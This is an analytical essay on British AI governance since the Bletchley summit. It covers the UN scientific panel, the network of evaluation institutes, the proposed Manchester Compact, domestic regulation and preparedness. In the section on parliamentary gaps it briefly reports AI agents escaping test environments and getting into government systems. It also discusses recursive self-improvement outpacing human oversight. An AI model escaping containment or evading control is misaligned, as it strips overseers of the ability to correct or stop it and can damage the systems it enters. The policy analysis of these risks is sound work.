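The UN has since created a body with a better claim to be the IPCC of AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which first met in March 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the panel's preliminary report, released on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights, security and child safety, a far wider field than frontier risk. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate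 on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a body loses authority if it fails to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. Nine months after the panel first met, it is too early to tell whether it can balance the two.

Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa and also chairs the report that Britain commissioned. Both groups warn that governments which wait for clear evidence of AI's risks may act too late. Britain deserves some credit for giving Bengio an international platform for that argument at Bletchley, more than two years before the UN panel met. But the UN runs the panel, which resembles the IPCC more closely than any other body in the field, including the one Britain supports. Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the 2026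 edition of the British-commissioned report, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to complement the UN's work.

### The network of institutes

Britain has a stronger position among the national institutes that test AI. Most of their work grew out of the summit, and Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, describe their network as close to a dozen agencies established after Bletchley. The network started in November 2024, and its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They made Britain the network's coordinator at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

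At the same meeting they changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits the work. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members completed their first joint guidance around a meeting in Seoul in July. The guidance advises outside evaluators on how to define the purpose of a test, choose suitable benchmarks, draw out what a model can really do, and keep proper logs.

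This is useful, because governments can't compare results if each tests models differently. But the guidance covers how to measure a model, not what a government should do when the measurements are alarming. China, India and Brazil all joined the Bletchley Declaration but do not belong to the network. The network meets Gill's test of having Britain at the front, though it has a narrower subject and fewer members than he probably had in mind.

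### Who sets the agenda

The summits after Bletchley moved away from AI safety. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and India in February 2026, and the later hosts brought their own priorities. In Paris, governments drew up a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which Britain and the United States declined to sign. India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. In his foreword to the International AI Safety Report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the Global South, safety was closely connected with inclusion and with fair access to data and computing power.

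This is partly a success by the standard Chatham House set in 2023. It had hoped the summit would start a process that gave the Global South due prominence, and it suggested that a country without much AI capacity might help to host a later meeting. India has far more capacity than such a country, but it used its turn as host to raise the concerns of poorer countries. The same development is a failure by Gill's October standard, because Britain started a series of summits and then lost control of their subject.

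It is doubtful whether anyone sets a global AI agenda. Chatham House (March 2026) concluded that international AI governance "has so far failed". Its researchers blamed the United States and China for putting national advantage ahead of cooperation, rather than a lack of foresight. They also thought that middle powers were falling further behind, and that states should therefore prepare to act together after an AI crisis. Britain cannot lead in setting an agenda that the two main AI powers do not share.

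The United States has not withdrawn entirely. It was still a member of the network of institutes in July 2026, and in October it dropped its objection to British testing of new American models. But it has resisted anything more political. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 September that the US would press the other members of the G20, the group of large economies, not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. Later that month President Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his position even with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Gill doubted that Britain could lead a regime that included both the United States and China, and no such regime exists.

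Britain is at the "forefront" if the word means doing much of the organising, but not if it means that other countries follow British priorities. It provides most of the secretariat for one international body and coordinates another. Gill probably meant the more demanding sense, because he wrote of a network "setting the global agenda", and in that sense the gamble had not succeeded by October 2026. Britain does comfortably have the seat at the table that he recommended in November 2023.

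### The Manchester Compact

Britain made a new attempt to lead around the time the three years ran out. In September 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that Britain wanted to act as an "honest broker" and draw up a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that he spoke a few hours after Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence".

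Burnham gave details on 30 November, when he appeared before a committee of senior MPs. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would have four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly
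- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks
- the public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

His stated reason was that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Barker (2026) reports in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that the leaders' summit will take place in Manchester in November 2027. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee have asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027.

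None of this counts towards Gill's test, because Burnham announced the compact a month after the deadline and other governments have not agreed to it. The G20 presidency does not itself show that Bletchley gave Britain influence, since members take turns to hold it. AISI's reputation is better evidence of that influence, because Britain built it up after the summit and Burnham can now offer AISI's help in exchange for cooperation.

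The G20 also suits the purpose better than the network of institutes, since it includes China, India and Brazil as well as the United States and the EU. But it works by consensus, and Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, warns that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) had recommended in October that Britain help advance cooperation among middle powers. That cooperation could go ahead without either country, but it would not bind the companies that build the most capable models.

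Burnham has asked for shared principles and standards, not a new oversight body, so his plan doesn't directly contradict what Washington said it would tell the G20. The guardrail on independent checks is likely to be the hardest to agree on, because it would mainly affect American and Chinese developers. AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami later in December 2026, where the other members can discuss them.

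## Regulating AI and preparing for it at home

Parliament and British regulators will still decide which rules apply to people who build, sell or use AI in Britain, whatever the G20 agrees in 2027. The IfG's 2023 explainer covered those rules, and Gill and Shepley asked what else the country would need.

### The white paper and the regulators

In March 2023 the government published a white paper with five principles for AI: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest a decision and get redress. The principles were not legally binding. Regulators would apply them in the fields they already covered. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would deal with AI-generated content online, and the Financial Conduct Authority would deal with AI in finance. Ministers hoped this would be quick and consistent. They also expected to need legislation later to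 clarify regulators' mandates, once Parliament had time.

The Institute for Government pointed out that this was demanding for the regulators, each of which had to maintain its own expertise and keep pace as models improved. Several had already acted separately. The Financial Conduct Authority had opened a "digital sandbox" where firms could test products, the Information Commissioner's Office had issued guidance on data protection, and the NHS had its own checks for AI in healthcare. A company that sold one general purpose model to a bank and a hospital would have to work through several sets of guidance about the same product.

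Ministers proposed central functions to monitor the system and build regulators' skills. The IfG was unsure these would be strong enough, and the government conceded that more might be needed.

That doubt has lasted. According to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, a Lords committee that studied large language models wanted ministers to resource the central support teams faster and give some regulators powers to investigate and impose penalties. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), still listed fragmented regulation among the problems with existing protections. The committee wants a new oversight body with authority over the whole AI supply chain, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. On 30 November 2026, Burnham announced an AI cabinet committee, which he will chair.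 It should help departments work together, but it only partly meets the IfG's concern because the regulators are largely independent of ministers.

Unlike Britain, the EU places legal duties directly on the companies that develop AI models. Its AI Act, still a draft when the IfG wrote, sorts AI systems by risk and puts strict legal controls on those it classes as high risk. The IfG expected most general-purpose AI to fall into that class, but the final law, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for developers of the most powerful ones.

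The IfG thought Britain might benefit from attracting firms that wanted more freedom, but it also worried that early mistakes are hard to correct. Technology companies had influenced the first rules on social media, which protected platforms from liability for what their users posted and made it difficult for governments to regulate online harms later.

### Rules on building AI and rules on using it

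Gill and Shepley started from the difference between developing AI, such as training a new model, and applying it, such as when an employer uses the model to screen job applicants.

Gill and Shepley thought Britain would gain little in the long run from limits on AI development stricter than international standards. Developers could move abroad, or stay and fall behind competitors, and somebody would build the technology anyway. Open source models, which anyone can test and adapt, were already spreading. A national government can more easily control how AI is used, since an employer in Leeds who screens applicants with AI is subject to British law wherever the model came from. They therefore wanted strong safety and ethical standards for the use of AI, and caution about restricting its development.

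The Institute for Government accepted that domestic controls might delay a technology, but argued that "this time is only worth buying if it is used well", either to build international agreement or to prepare the population. Because international agreement depends on other countries and only a country's own government can prepare its population, the institute recommended much more work on preparedness.

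A later court case supports their point about location. Getty Images sued Stability AI, which develops an image generator, for copying its pictures. Breese (2026) recounts in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain.

The argument is weaker against rules that apply to the sale of a model. If a developer had to meet a safety standard before selling to British customers, moving its laboratory to another country would not exempt it. It could still withhold the product, and Britain's market is much smaller than the EU's, so ministers would have to judge how strict they could make the standard. Gill and Shepley did not discuss this middle course in detail.

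They allowed one possible exception, saying that some scenarios could call for "much more costly precautionary and protectionist approaches" if existential threats from artificial general intelligence "came closer to materialising". They thought this was far from certain. They also said it would be essential to define where general purpose AI ends and the more dangerous kind begins, but did not attempt a definition.

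### The five areas of preparedness

Gill and Shepley listed at least five areas in which the government should prepare:

- **Misinformation.** Detection tools and regulation might both fail to keep up with deepfakes, so people of all ages would need to learn how to judge artificial content.
- **Employment.** AI could hit the service and knowledge jobs in which Britain specialises. A town with many call centres might need welfare support and retraining, as mining areas had when the pits closed.
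- **Economic change.** Consumers who no longer knew what to believe might turn to a few famous brands, and the resulting concentration could require a different approach to competition policy.
- **Vital infrastructure.** The government might have to insulate financial, defence and energy systems from general purpose AI, for instance through tougher cyber-security requirements.
- **Rights.** People affected by an automated decision would need a way to challenge it that did not presume the machine was right. Copyright and privacy law might also need an overhaul.

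The list covers harms that were mostly outside the agenda at Bletchley, and none of them depends on AI becoming smarter than people, so the advice is sensible even for a minister who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense. Its weakness is that it contains more problems than policies. Gill and Shepley gave no costs or deadlines and did not say which department should do what.

### Legislation since 2023

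Sunak's government published its response to the white paper consultation in February 2024. It kept the principles non-statutory, offered regulators £10 million to improve their skills and asked the main ones to publish their plans. It also accepted that the developers of the most capable general-purpose models might eventually need binding requirements.

Labour went further in its manifesto for the July 2024 election, promising binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out the government's legislative plans, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. Ministers then delayed the bill. Parallel Parliament (2026) records that on 4 June 2026 Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, was still asking the government for its assessment of the case for a cross-sector AI bill.

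In the meantime, ministers defended an approach much like that of 2023. In a written answer in January 2026, Narayan pointed to existing law on data protection, competition, equality and online safety. In another in April, he said that regulators should deal with nearly all AI systems "at the point of use". Gill and Shepley would probably agree, but the manifesto promise concerned the small minority of systems that this does not cover.

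By the autumn Narayan had a seat in cabinet and was under more pressure to legislate. At the Labour conference he argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that the minister was "overstating the position under English law". A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, which is much weaker than a ban. Copyright law also would not stop a developer who paid for all its data from training a dangerous model.

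Days later, Narayan's emphasis had changed. In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not rely on law alone. He recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little until 1833, when it created an inspectorate, with only four inspectors at first. He meant that a state needs expert institutions as well as statutes. The comparison also suggests a gap in Britain's system, because Parliament gave the factory inspectors a right to enter the mills, and AISI has no such right over AI companies.

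The measures accompanying the speech were mainly about security. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), two pilots using frontier AI had helped to find and fix more than a thousand weaknesses in government systems, and ministers would extend the programme. Officials would work out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which can carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Ministers would also consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and its wider regime to deal with loss of control and to have serious AI incidents and near misses reported.

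Only the first of these was under way on any scale. The government promised only to explore, examine or consider the rest. Narayan told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he had no power to stop them from releasing it.

### The ten gaps

The day after Narayan's speech, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain why they had left over safety concerns. It then questioned representatives of four leading developers, AISI and senior officials, as it reported in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Five weeks later it published *Guardrails for growth*. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety and governance of frontier AI, and identified ten gaps:

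1. no definition of which harms and levels of risk are acceptable
2. no statutory power to obtain access to models
3. no independent verification of companies' safety claims
4. too little control over training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release
5. no evidence of safety before release
6. no mandatory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment
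8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
9. inadequate liability and redress
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

The eighth gap mainly concerns open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. Developers cannot recall these models, and the MPs expected low-cost Chinese ones to spread through the economy.

The MPs do not think a single law could close all ten gaps. They suggest combining targeted legislation with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. They justify this partly on economic grounds, citing OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth and arguing that businesses and the public will not adopt a technology they distrust. Gill and Shepley, by contrast, had treated strict rules on development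 as a likely cost to the economy.

Closing the fourth gap would conflict most clearly with the IfG's advice. Controls on training and on a company's internal use of its models are rules on development, which Gill and Shepley thought Britain should be slow to impose alone.

Events have weakened their distinction, though. In 2023 it was reasonable to expect a model to do most of its harm once somebody applied it, but AI agents have since broken out of test environments and got into government systems, as the MPs note. A rule on application does not help when a model causes damage before its developer has offered it to anyone.

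Location is still a problem. The agents that escaped in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, which, like most leading developers, is outside British jurisdiction. British controls on training could reach Google DeepMind's work in London, but Google could move much of that work if the controls were too strict. The case for British regulation is stronger for the gaps that concern release, such as evidence of safety and the power to halt deployment, where Britain has some leverage over foreign companies. Gill and Shepley's preference for international standards still looks right for training and containment, provided that such standards exist.

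### Whether the exception now applies

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the growing risks from AI, mainly from its use to build more AI. They told him that the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their conclusion that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The next day Burnham told MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point".

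The German blog ai-monitor summarises the letter's evidence in *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026). At OpenAI, the average researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for each day of their own, compared with half a day at the start of the year. At Anthropic, AI leads 26 per cent of research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports AISI's finding that the length of hacking task AI can complete by itself had been doubling every eight months, and by February was doubling in under five. The strongest models released since then are improving faster still.

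There is a good argument that this triggers the exception. Gill and Shepley required only that the threat had come closer, and AISI's directors use almost the same words about self-improvement. The directors also told Burnham that there is "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* explains why the two problems are connected. As AI does more of the research, each generation has more influence on the next, and faster progress leaves people less time to measure what a model can do and to test safeguards. Precautions that start after the process is complete would probably be too late.

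However, de Zoete and Burnikell said that they "remain highly uncertain", and they described the harm as "potentially significant", which is less severe than existential. AISI notes in its primer that people still set the research priorities and judge the results, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Rough (2026) observes in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that experts still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are. Gill and Shepley said only that a closer threat could require costly measures in some scenarios. Most of the research that worries AISI is happening in the United States, so a British ban on training would not stop it.

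On balance, the first half of the exception seems to apply, but the second half does not yet. The government's own specialists say that a route to systems beyond human control has become shorter, and it would be odd not to count that as coming closer. This is a strong reason to seek international limits and to take powers over what companies release in Britain, but a much weaker reason to limit British developers unilaterally.

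If Narayan is right that nobody could build superintelligence in Britain, the country would lose little from such limits, but they would not make it much safer. The boundary that Gill and Shepley wanted is still undefined. This omission resembles the first of the committee's ten gaps, and it leaves ministers with no agreed point at which to change their approach.

### Readiness in 2026

The IfG has returned to the subject of preparedness. Its podcast *Is Burnham ready for the rise of AI?*, with Alex Hern of *The Economist*, is about what the prime minister or anyone else can do to prepare for the next AI shock. In December 2026 it published *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*, with a summary line about how Burnham's government can navigate AI's risks.

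In its 2023 headline, the IfG called on "government – and society" to be ready to adapt to AI. In the new one, it gives the task to the government and describes what is coming as disruption. Both articles make five points, though not necessarily the same five. The IfG clearly still thinks readiness deserves attention in its own right.

Ministers have given vital infrastructure more attention than the other four areas in the 2023 list. The latest Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the rules for health, energy and water services, bring data centres into scope and require firms to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

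The bill was not yet law on 30 November 2026, three years after Gill and Shepley's article. The week before, an attack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and the Prime Minister's Office said the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. The bill may not protect that department even when it passes, because ministers have so far promised only to review whether its rules should cover government services.

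On economic change, the Government Office for Science has written five scenarios of how AI might develop so that departments can test their policies against them (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). This is useful groundwork because the government cannot know which future it will get. On misinformation, Narayan cites his ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. The ban addresses one cruel kind of deepfake, but Gill and Shepley were more worried about fraud and the quality of political debate.

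Gill and Shepley asked for better redress in 2023, but progress on rights looks slow. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people harmed by AI may struggle to discover what caused the harm, establish who is liable and get an effective remedy. It also saw limits to human oversight of automated decisions.

The gap between words and policy seems widest on employment. Narayan promised in October that the government would "never leave working people to bear the cost of this change". Powell (2026), in *The Consequences Of Inaction On AI-Driven Job Loss Are Coming Into View*, credits ministers with taking rapid progress in AI seriously, citing AISI, £500 million for Britain's own AI capability and a plan to make the country the G7's fastest adopter. None of these measures retrains call centre workers, and faster adoption could put more of their jobs at risk. IPPR's *Acceleration is not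 a strategy* (2026) calls AI policy "too timid" to protect people from the risks or to steer the technology towards public benefit.
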